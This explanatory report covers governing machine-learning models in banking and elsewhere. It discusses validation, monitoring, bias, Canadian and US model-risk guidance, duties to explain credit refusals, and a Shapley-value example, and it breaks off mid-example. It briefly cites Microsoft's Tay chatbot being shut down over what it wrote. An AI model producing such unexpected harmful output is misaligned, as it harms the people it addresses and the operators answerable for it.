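# The limits of governing machine-learning models through their development and operation

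## What model governance controls, and the four obstacles it meets

Model governance is the control of a machine-learning model through its development and operation. It consists of documentation, testing, independent checks, formal approval, monitoring, and rules about who may change what. A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples. Developers choose a type of model and a body of past data, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the data. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to identify patients who are getting worse. Nobody writes the decision rule down, so an organisation governs the process that produces the rule and the conditions under which the rule runs. It cannot read the rule and amend a clause, as it could with a written policy.

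The engineering side of this work is called MLOps (machine learning operations), the practice of deploying, monitoring and updating models in live use. The paperwork and the engineering are merging. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), an overview of how AI changes software development, describes company policies becoming automatic checks and development software generating much of the documentation.

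*Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses* (Schneider, Abraham and colleagues, 2022) describes model governance as a new area alongside the older governance of data and IT systems. It is new for most companies, but US bank regulators have long had guidance on models, and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) first issued its own in 2017.

### The life of a governed model

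The current Canadian text, OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated banks and insurers. OSFI published the final version on 11 September 2025, according to *Strengthening decision-making with OSFI's E-23 Model Risk Management Guideline* (2025), by the consultancy Protiviti. Suppose a bank under this guideline wants a model to flag card payments that look fraudulent.

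The model's owner first writes down what the model is for, which payments it covers and what staff will do with its output, which here means holding the payment and phoning the customer. For machine learning, OSFI also wants the owner to consider how much explanation the use requires and whether the model could produce biased outcomes. The bank then enters the model in an inventory and gives it a risk rating, which determines how strict the later controls will be. These steps assume that people can state the purpose in advance and will use the model only for that purpose.

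Staff then check the data, looking for outliers and missing values. OSFI expects the data to be accurate, up to date, traceable to their source and representative of the people the model will be used on, with biases "understood and managed". This approach relies heavily on the assumption that staff can find a bias, measure it and remove it.

During training, the developers record their method, its limits, and their criteria for choosing between versions of the model. They test the versions, usually by holding a random portion of the data out of training and comparing each version's answers on it with the known correct answers. The bank assumes that it can measure the model's errors before they affect any customer, and that the model's behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour in use.

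Validation checks that a model works as intended for its use, and is ideally done by people independent of the developers. OSFI's reviewers assess whether the method is sound, recheck the data and confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". Someone outside the project must therefore be able to check an individual output as well as count how often outputs are right.

An authorized person or committee then approves or rejects the model. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them, or if the people involved can justify the use. This is reasonable, but it covers only the weaknesses that someone has found. At deployment, engineers confirm that the live data match the development data, test the model in the live environment and put it under change control, so that nobody alters it without a record and a sign-off. The assumption is that the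 data will continue to match after release, or that someone will notice when they stop matching.

*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), a plan for the American particle physics laboratory, describes a typical monitoring routine in which people watch the model, respond to alarms when its performance or inputs change unexpectedly, and then adjust a threshold, retrain the model or replace it. OSFI tells banks to define for themselves how much change should set off an alarm. US federal guidance on buying AI requires ongoing monitoring but, as *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) points out, gives no baseline for detecting a change in the data and no threshold for retraining.

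Retraining on newer data repeats much of the cycle. In *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales-forecasting system, a retrained model is "a candidate, not an automatic replacement". Reviewers compare it with the current model, look for market segments where it performs worse, and record who approved the switch. They also keep the old version ready, along with its data definitions and calibration, because the model file alone would not restore the earlier service.

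Most of this is good practice, but OSFI concedes that even a well-structured framework "cannot eliminate model risk". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) complain in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that too many of the tools organisations use for this work concentrate on technical stages such as statistical modelling, neglect the earlier question of what the system is worth, and treat end users as an afterthought.

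### Four obstacles

Four difficulties recur, and each undercuts one of the assumptions above.

- **Outputs nobody can explain.** Radiologists in a case that Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, recount struggled with predictions that diverged from their own judgement, because the tool's interface told them so little.
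- **Misclassification**, the assignment of a case to the wrong class. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, recall the false arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.
- **Unexpected behaviour.** Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay after only a few hours because of what it was writing.
- **Bias that survives correction.** A public health initiative in India needed to find people whom caste had shut out of care but could not safely record anyone's caste, and a bias against a group is hard to correct when the data do not show who belongs to it.

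Schneider and colleagues list several of these among the reasons companies find AI hard to rely on. They write that AI gives "unexpected results that are partly beyond the control of an organization", and that the guarantees on its performance are largely statistical. Such guarantees apply to the average of many cases, so they provide very little assurance about the result for the next customer.

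### Opacity

Opacity is the inability of people to tell how a model reached an output. Sometimes the cause is secrecy. A vendor may refuse to disclose even a simple model, but a contract or a law can require disclosure. Sometimes the cause is a lack of skill. A manager who cannot read code gains nothing from disclosure, but the bank can hire someone who can. Complexity is harder to deal with. A large neural network combines millions of parameters or more, and even developers with full access and the necessary skill cannot follow how these produce a particular score. They can switch to a simpler model or offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Schneider and colleagues note that such methods may or may not be enough for anyone to understand the model.

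*AI governance*, a 2023 research review by Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues, found that researchers see the "black box" and opacity as challenges that need technical solutions. That view fits opacity caused by complexity, but not opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill, where the obstacle is a commercial or staffing decision. The review also cites a computer scientist who disagrees, Joshua Kroll. He holds that AI systems are fundamentally understandable and that their present inscrutability could result from power dynamics in the field. If Kroll is right, some of the opacity attributed to complexity exists because people choose not to explain the systems.

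The review also distinguishes transparency of the algorithm from transparency of the whole system, which matters to anyone affected by a decision. The bank might explain a fraud score perfectly and the customer still not know why the card stopped working, because a cut-off, an internal rule and an employee also played a part in blocking it.

### Counting errors

A fraud model usually gives each payment a score, and the bank picks a threshold above which a score triggers an action. To see how well this works, the bank sorts its test cases by whether they were actually fraudulent and whether they scored above the threshold. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. The one below uses invented figures for 10,000 past payments.

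| | Model flags it | Model lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Genuine | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the property the model is meant to detect, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that the model wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Although the model flags only 2% of genuine payments, about seven in ten of the payments it flags are genuine, because genuine payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since this model gets 97.8% of payments right and a model that never flagged anything would get 99%.

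The dependence on the base rate is exact. Write *s* for the share of real frauds that the model catches (0.8 in the table), *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If fraud falls to one payment in a thousand while *s* and *f* stay the same, the value drops from 29% to just under 4%, even though the model hasn't changed. A figure that a supplier measured honestly in one population can therefore be badly misleading in another.

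Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose at a stricter setting the model catches 50 of the frauds and flags 50 genuine payments. Half its alerts are now correct, but it misses half the fraud. Better data or a better model can reduce both errors at once, but someone still has to choose the setting for any given model. That choice depends on how harmful a missed fraud and a blocked card are, and on whose losses count.

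The table also requires the true answer for every case. In operation, staff investigate the payments that the model flags and mostly leave the others alone, so they discover false negatives late, when a customer complains, or never.

### Behaviour outside the test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a guarantee about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. This is a narrower guarantee than people tend to read into the test. It no longer holds under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was built on.

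Schneider and colleagues distinguish two forms of change. In virtual drift, the mix of inputs changes, as when younger people start using a system designed for adults. In real drift, the correct answer for the same input changes, as when a new regulation makes an action illegal. A bank's fraud model faces virtual drift when the bank signs up thousands of students, and real drift when thieves learn to imitate ordinary shopping. The cause can also be mundane. Reinmund and colleagues cite a hospital that changed the sensitivity of a blood test while introducing a warning system for deteriorating patients, so the model's inputs were no longer on the scale it was designed for.

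Good monitoring can catch much of this. The usual test, which scores a model on held-out data, cannot catch a problem that D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, call underspecification, in which many different models fit the data and pass the test equally well, and training returns one of them more or less at random. They trained models repeatedly on the same data and varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets, among other things, the parameters from which training starts. The resulting models scored equally well on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which probe behaviour with specially designed inputs. This happened in every application the team examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

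Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data. One skin-lesion model relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was informative in that data, so any model with the best possible test score would have used it. With underspecification, a sound model may well exist among those with equal test scores, but the developers lack a test that would pick it out.

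Part of the remedy is technical. Testers can compare performance across subgroups, try the model on deliberately shifted data, or alter one feature of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not. They still have to think of the right feature, and often the people who know which one to test are those who do the work. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) addresses this problem in a prostate cancer risk model by building clinicians' expectations into it.

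### Bias

Data are biased when they do not represent the population under study, and a model trained on them may treat people unfairly. Schneider and colleagues add that developers typically optimise for a single measure, such as the number of correct decisions. If most images in a dataset show people of one race, errors on people of other races barely lower that number. They cite Amazon's recruitment tool as an example of how biased decisions can harm a company's reputation.

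Correction often falls short because bias can arise in a system's design, code or data, and each source needs its own remedy, a point Birkstedt and colleagues take from earlier research. A team that rebalances the data may not fix a bias in the choice of what to predict. Retraining can also make a model less fair. The differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between equally accurate models also affected fairness, so a new version can treat people less evenly than its predecessor even when its accuracy score is unchanged.

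Developers also have to decide what fair treatment would consist of before they can measure it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve the vagueness of calling a system safe or ethical, and that developers need to deliberate with the people the system affects. It traces the continuing harms of AI to the socio-technical gap, an older idea.

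### The socio-technical gap

The idea comes from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people use computers to work together. Ackerman (2000), in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, defined the gap as the distance between the social needs designers know a system should meet and those the technology can meet. The main example was P3P, a planned web standard under which a browser would compare each site's declared privacy practices with the user's stated preferences. Ackerman imagined a professor who hides a home phone number from all students but not from colleagues, and then wants to give it to one prized undergraduate. People handle such situations every day without deliberation, but software makes them set up categories, switch between them explicitly, and be definite where they would rather stay vague.

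Ackerman argued that the gap was inherent and not simply a result of designers' ignorance of social life, since people in the field understood the problem well and still could not solve it. Ackerman found it hard to dismiss the suggestion that people might adapt to the machines instead, and answered only that they should not do so unknowingly. Ackerman also could not rule out that machine learning or some other technique would close the gap, but pointed to at least twenty years of failed attempts and proposed treating the gap as lasting until somebody proved otherwise.

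That last argument is weaker now, because present-day language models handle context and ambiguity far better than anything available in 2000. But governance adds a rigidity of its own, because a validator needs a written purpose, a threshold and a definition of error. Each of these fixes something that the people concerned would otherwise adjust from case to case.

The gap also accounts for failures that greater accuracy would not fix. Reinmund and colleagues did fieldwork with an English fall-prevention programme and reviewed 22 studies of tools in use. They describe child-welfare workers who were concerned about immediate danger to a child, while their tool predicted the long-term risk of another referral. Even if every prediction were correct, the tool would not be predicting what the workers needed to know. Reinmund and colleagues criticise Ackerman's theory for locating the problem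 in design alone, because users also change what a tool does by improvising around it.

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, applied the idea to model testing. They treat an evaluation as a proxy for what people need, and judge it by how close it comes to the real setting (context realism) and whether it measures what matters to the people there (human requirement realism). A held-out accuracy score for the fraud model costs little to compute but does poorly on both. Watching the bank's analysts work through a month of alerts would do well on both, but would be slow and expensive. Liao and Xiao accept this trade-off between realism and cost, provided that evaluators say what their proxy leaves out. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (2023) argues similarly that explanations of model outputs have to serve a person in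 a particular job as well as describe a computation.

Kou and colleagues study the distance between what machine-learning researchers claim for their methods and what the methods deliver, and they refuse to call it a socio-technical gap. They argue that the term suggests practitioners will eventually close the gap with enough social input. They also argue that it places responsibility on those who design and deploy systems rather than on the researchers who made the claims. The first argument is unfair to Ackerman, who expected the gap to endure. It has more force against the word "narrowing" in Liao and Xiao's title, and still more against an organisation that adds a consultation step to its checklist and considers the matter closed. The second argument also applies to ordinary governance. A bank that buys its fraud model from a supplier takes on the supplier's claims too, and OSFI's guideline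 makes the bank responsible for checking them.

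## US bank rules that stop short of generative AI

Banking has the longest-running regime of model governance. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve expanded this into guidance on every stage of a model's life. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance's withdrawal.

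On 17 April 2026 the three agencies, which have more practice in governing models than any other regulators, replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. It covers machine-learning models such as fraud detectors and credit scores. For now, it excludes the newest kinds of model: generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems.

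### The 2011 guidance

Regulators issued SR 11-7 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crash, and too few people inside the banks were in a position to object.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) traced model risk to two causes: errors in a model and misuse of a sound one. The agencies' main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives, and one whose memos go unanswered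 has too little influence. The agencies expected little challenge from a model's own users, who seldom question results that favour them.

The rest of the guidance was demanding. Banks were to use validators who had no stake in whether a model passed, and to review every model at least once a year. They were also to log the cases in which staff overrode a model and study how those overrides turned out. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), adds that documentation should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates. This is close to impossible for a large neural network, because even its developers cannot trace how it produces an individual score.

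### What changed in 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly concerned | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and model use | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing in the organisation |
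| Validators' independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review counts for more than organisational structure |
| Review | At least yearly | Timing depends on the model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new guidance, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), attributes the loosening partly to complaints that examiners had applied the old version more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks.

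The main addition in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is a scheme for rating risk. A bank first assesses a model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data quality. It then assesses the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose (such as meeting a regulatory requirement). A bank may do little more than list and monitor an immaterial model, but a material one calls for much closer oversight.

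The definition of model risk has also become narrower. In 2011 it covered the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs, and it now covers only adverse *financial* consequences. The guidance was never mainly about harm to customers, such as being stranded abroad with a blocked card, but the new wording makes it easier to leave such harm out of the rating unless it costs the bank money.

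### Where the method strains on an opaque model

Suppose the bank's card-fraud model is a large neural network with 200 inputs. Its materiality is easy to rate because the bank can count the payments it screens without looking inside it. Inherent risk is harder to rate because it rises with the number of assumptions and how critical they are. A statistician who builds a regression (a formula that gives each input a fixed weight) can list its assumptions, but nobody has such a list for the network. The bank can only record that the model is complex and order closer oversight, which that complexity makes harder to carry out.

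Effective challenge is difficult in practice because a reviewer can find a fault in the network without being able to say what to change. For example, the reviewer may discover that the network blocks too many cards belonging to people who travel for work. If the model were a regression, the reviewer could point to the weight responsible and argue for changing it. The developers would usually have to retrain the network instead, and D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining can change behaviour that the standard test does not measure.

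Machine learning makes **conceptual soundness** the hardest part of validation. A model is conceptually sound if its design makes sense, regardless of whether its answers have been right so far. In 2011 the agencies wanted published research supporting the method and an assessment of each choice of variable. A validator could check, for example, that an unusually large payment raises the fraud score. In the network, the effect of a payment's size may depend on the other 199 inputs, so there may be no single effect to check.

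The agencies now accept substitutes for examining a model's theory. They write that doing so may matter for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Interpretability measures estimate which inputs influenced an output, and benchmarking compares a model's outputs with those of another model or data source. Both are sensible, but they provide evidence about how a model behaves, whereas conceptual soundness was supposed to provide a reason to expect good behaviour in untested conditions.

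Benchmarking has another weakness when the model is opaque. A bank buys a neural network hoping it will outperform simpler models, so it should expect their outputs to differ. The validator then has to decide whether the network has found a real pattern or made a mistake, and often can't tell until the outcome is known. Similar outputs aren't conclusive either, because two models trained on similar data may well share the same errors. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a good match could give a bank false comfort.

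Sensitivity analysis, another test from 2011, seems better suited to opaque models because it needs only inputs and outputs. The validator makes small changes to the inputs and checks that the score stays within an expected range. The agencies also advised changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions. With 200 inputs there are 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples, and each input can be changed by different amounts. A computer can run many of these tests, but someone still has to set the expected range, which requires a theory of how the inputs relate to fraud that the validator doesn't have.

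**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's outputs with what happened. It is the check least affected by opacity, because it doesn't require knowing how the model works. Its standard form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to build the model. Suppose a credit model predicts a 2% default rate for 10,000 loans, or 200 defaults. If the loans default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the count should fall between 173 and 227 about 95% of the time. If 260 borrowers default, the model has failed the test.

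Finding the cause of such a miss is harder. The 2011 text has banks work out whether it comes from a missing factor, a wrongly specified relationship between factors, or chance. The arithmetic above can show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the other two, and little else can if the model is opaque. The arithmetic also assumes that borrowers default independently, which is roughly the mistake that banks made before 2008. In a recession borrowers default together, so the true range is far wider than the formula suggests.

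Outcomes analysis is also slow, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a long-term loan was a good one. The agencies say its purpose is "to test the model, not individual forecast values", so a bank can pass every back-test without knowing whether it treated a given customer correctly.

**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. It also tracks the limitations that developers found at the start, but for an opaque model these are bound to be incomplete. Overrides can help reveal others. When fraud analysts keep releasing payments that the network has stopped, they are reporting a weakness that its developers may not have known about. The 2011 guidance treated frequent overrides as a sign that a model needed revision. Orrick notes that the new text drops the detailed treatment of overrides. This is a strange cut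 to make as models become harder to inspect, although banks remain free to keep the practice.

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies concede that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and they advise users to learn a model's limits and supplement its output with other analysis. They also let a bank use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and the bank adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. When the model is opaque, the bank has trouble judging how much risk remains and therefore how strict those controls should be.

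### Sound models used badly, and models the bank cannot open

According to both the 2011 and 2026 texts, a sound, accurate model can still carry high risk if people misuse it. For example, if a manager starts using the bank's accurate fraud scores to decide which accounts to close, customers could lose their accounts because of a score built to justify a phone call about one payment. A test of the model would find nothing wrong, because the model hasn't changed. The guidance treats any extension of a model's use as a reason for fresh analysis, but this safeguard works only if somebody tells the validators about the new use.

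The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys from a vendor, because the vendor treats them as proprietary. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design and development data. A bank without the bargaining power to demand disclosure will have to rely on outcomes analysis, which has the limits already described.

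The agencies are also revising their separate guidance on suppliers, which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called vague in scope and application. In November they gave the public more time to comment on the draft, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### Footnote 3

A footnote to the definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management.

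The exclusion has a limited effect because the guidance has little force even over the models it covers. It sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under another footnote, the agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. Other legal duties, such as telling borrowers why they were refused, apply whether or not the guidance covers a model. The immediate loss is that examiners asking about a chatbot have no agreed account of good validation to refer to, as they do for a fraud model.

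The agencies may have found their method unsuitable for generative AI, and there is a good case for that view. SR 26-2 defines a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and the 2011 definition also required a quantitative output. A letter drafted by a language model is not an estimate, and there is no later event to compare it with in a back-test. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech given ten days after the guidance came out, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies "may require a different approach".

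But the method does partly fit generative AI. A bank could use a language model to estimate the probability of default from a loan file. That would be a quantitative estimate the bank could back-test like any other, yet the footnote excludes it. Much of the rest of the method would also apply, including a written purpose, an inventory, independent challenge and control over changes. Opacity can't explain the exclusion either, since a neural network that detects fraud may be just as hard to understand and remains in scope.

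The other interpretation is that the agencies are waiting. Their stated reason, that the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving", supports this because it describes a problem of timing. Their examiners' behaviour supports it too. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes the OCC and the Federal Reserve asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked who had the authority to shut a system down, and how the bank would leave a vendor after a security breach. The sources said that regulators feared formal guidance would be out of date soon after they issued it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that bankers still have to face the risks while the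 regulators hold back.

Waiting explains more of the evidence, but the two interpretations are compatible, because a regulator unsure how to adapt a method has good reason to wait. The objection in American Banker applies to both. It is that dropping a framework that fits badly is reasonable, but dropping it without a replacement is risky. The article's particular concern is networks of agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. SR 11-7 was written for a single model with a named owner and an independent validator. When a payment goes wrong after passing through five agents, it may be unclear whose model failed.

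### What has come since

In April the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future". Such a request is a formal call for comment and imposes no rules. The OCC said the request would address model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In June Reuters still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

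In November the OCC, acting on its own, gave its examiners a framework for what it now calls "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that covers everything previously known as artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the others. It disclosed that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed it.

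The framework suggests rating a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The OCC has in effect conceded that a model's complexity is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Under SR 26-2, though, the simple agent would probably not count as a model, because the definition excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

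Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to adapt them, however, because the same prompt can produce different answers and because vendors keep updating their models. Vendor updates are the more serious problem for model governance, because validation covers only a particular version, and a bank that rents a model may find that the version it validated is gone within months. The framework guides only the OCC's examiners and creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks.

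Some state officials want faster action. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. Pape (2026) also reports, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that state attorneys general pressed Congress that month to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion of agentic AI. Harker (2026) takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

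### Canada's broader guideline

Canada's *Guideline E-23*, issued by OSFI, has no equivalent of the $30 billion threshold and addresses machine learning directly. The American agencies present interpretability measures as one practical option, while OSFI expects explainable outputs. Friesen (2026) put this more strongly in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, writing in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. That may be impossible to prove for a large neural network, and much will depend on what OSFI accepts as appropriate.

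The broader guideline is not yet in force, and Canada's rules may still change. Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*, reported in October that OSFI was considering new minimum standards for banks because frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and autonomous agents were creating new risks.

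## Explaining a refused loan

Validators who can't follow a credit model can still use back-tests and benchmarks, but rejected applicants can't, and they usually just want to know why the lender refused them and what would have changed the decision. In the United States and the European Union, the lender is legally required to answer at least part of that. If the model is opaque, the lender usually relies on a post-hoc explanation method. Such a method can describe the model accurately and still leave the lender considerable choice about which reason to put first.

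### The American duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It can't simply cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, according to the rule as quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions.

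The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes its official interpretation as *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to say so. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender can therefore comply by giving a short list of factors, provided they are the actual principal reasons.

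In 2022 the bureau applied this duty to machine learning. It issued a circular telling lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the sample forms lenders use for refusals, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

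The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal left the statute, the regulation and the official interpretations unchanged. The bureau withdrew 67 documents at once and criticised none of them individually. NCLC campaigns for borrowers, but its legal point is hard to dispute. However, the bureau also said that it was reducing its own enforcement and leaving most of the work to others.

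In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes, for example, a narrower definition of the statements that unlawfully discourage people from applying. The amendments did not change the duty to give reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations challenged the amendments in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October.

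The CFPB may also have issued a newer circular. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a risk-management company, describes a May 2026 circular that restates the 2022 position. No other source appears to confirm it, but this matters little because the regulation imposes the underlying duty either way.

### The European right to an explanation

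European law requires more than a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision concluded that the company had already done enough.

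The customer sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the customer received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the explanation against them.

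According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain, in terms the person can follow, what data it used and what it actually did with them to reach the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not use it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

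The GDPR right applies only if the decision is automated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively. A lender therefore can't avoid the right simply by having an employee formally approve the result.

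Two newer rights overlap with this one. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing can ask for a clear explanation of it, put their case to a person and have the decision reviewed. These provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, according to the SmarterArticles essay *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

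Article 86 may matter less to borrowers than it appears to. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore governs credit scoring instead. It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as lending until 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter (*Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte). Article 86 is outside those sections, so it arguably applies already, but it depends on a definition of "high-risk" in the postponed part.

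### Shapley values, worked by hand

To find the reasons for an opaque model's decision, lenders usually use tools that run the model on altered inputs and measure how the score changes. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated to earn them. In SHAP, the players are the features (the pieces of information about the applicant), and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison score.

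The formula needs a way to leave a feature out. One common answer is to replace the applicant's value with that of a comparison applicant. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's score when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the comparison applicant's. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

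where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight, and it has a simple origin. If the features switch over one at a time, in every possible order, the Shapley value is the average change that occurs when feature *i* has its turn.

Consider an invented model with three features, with money in thousands of dollars:

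score = income − debt × (1 + missed payments).

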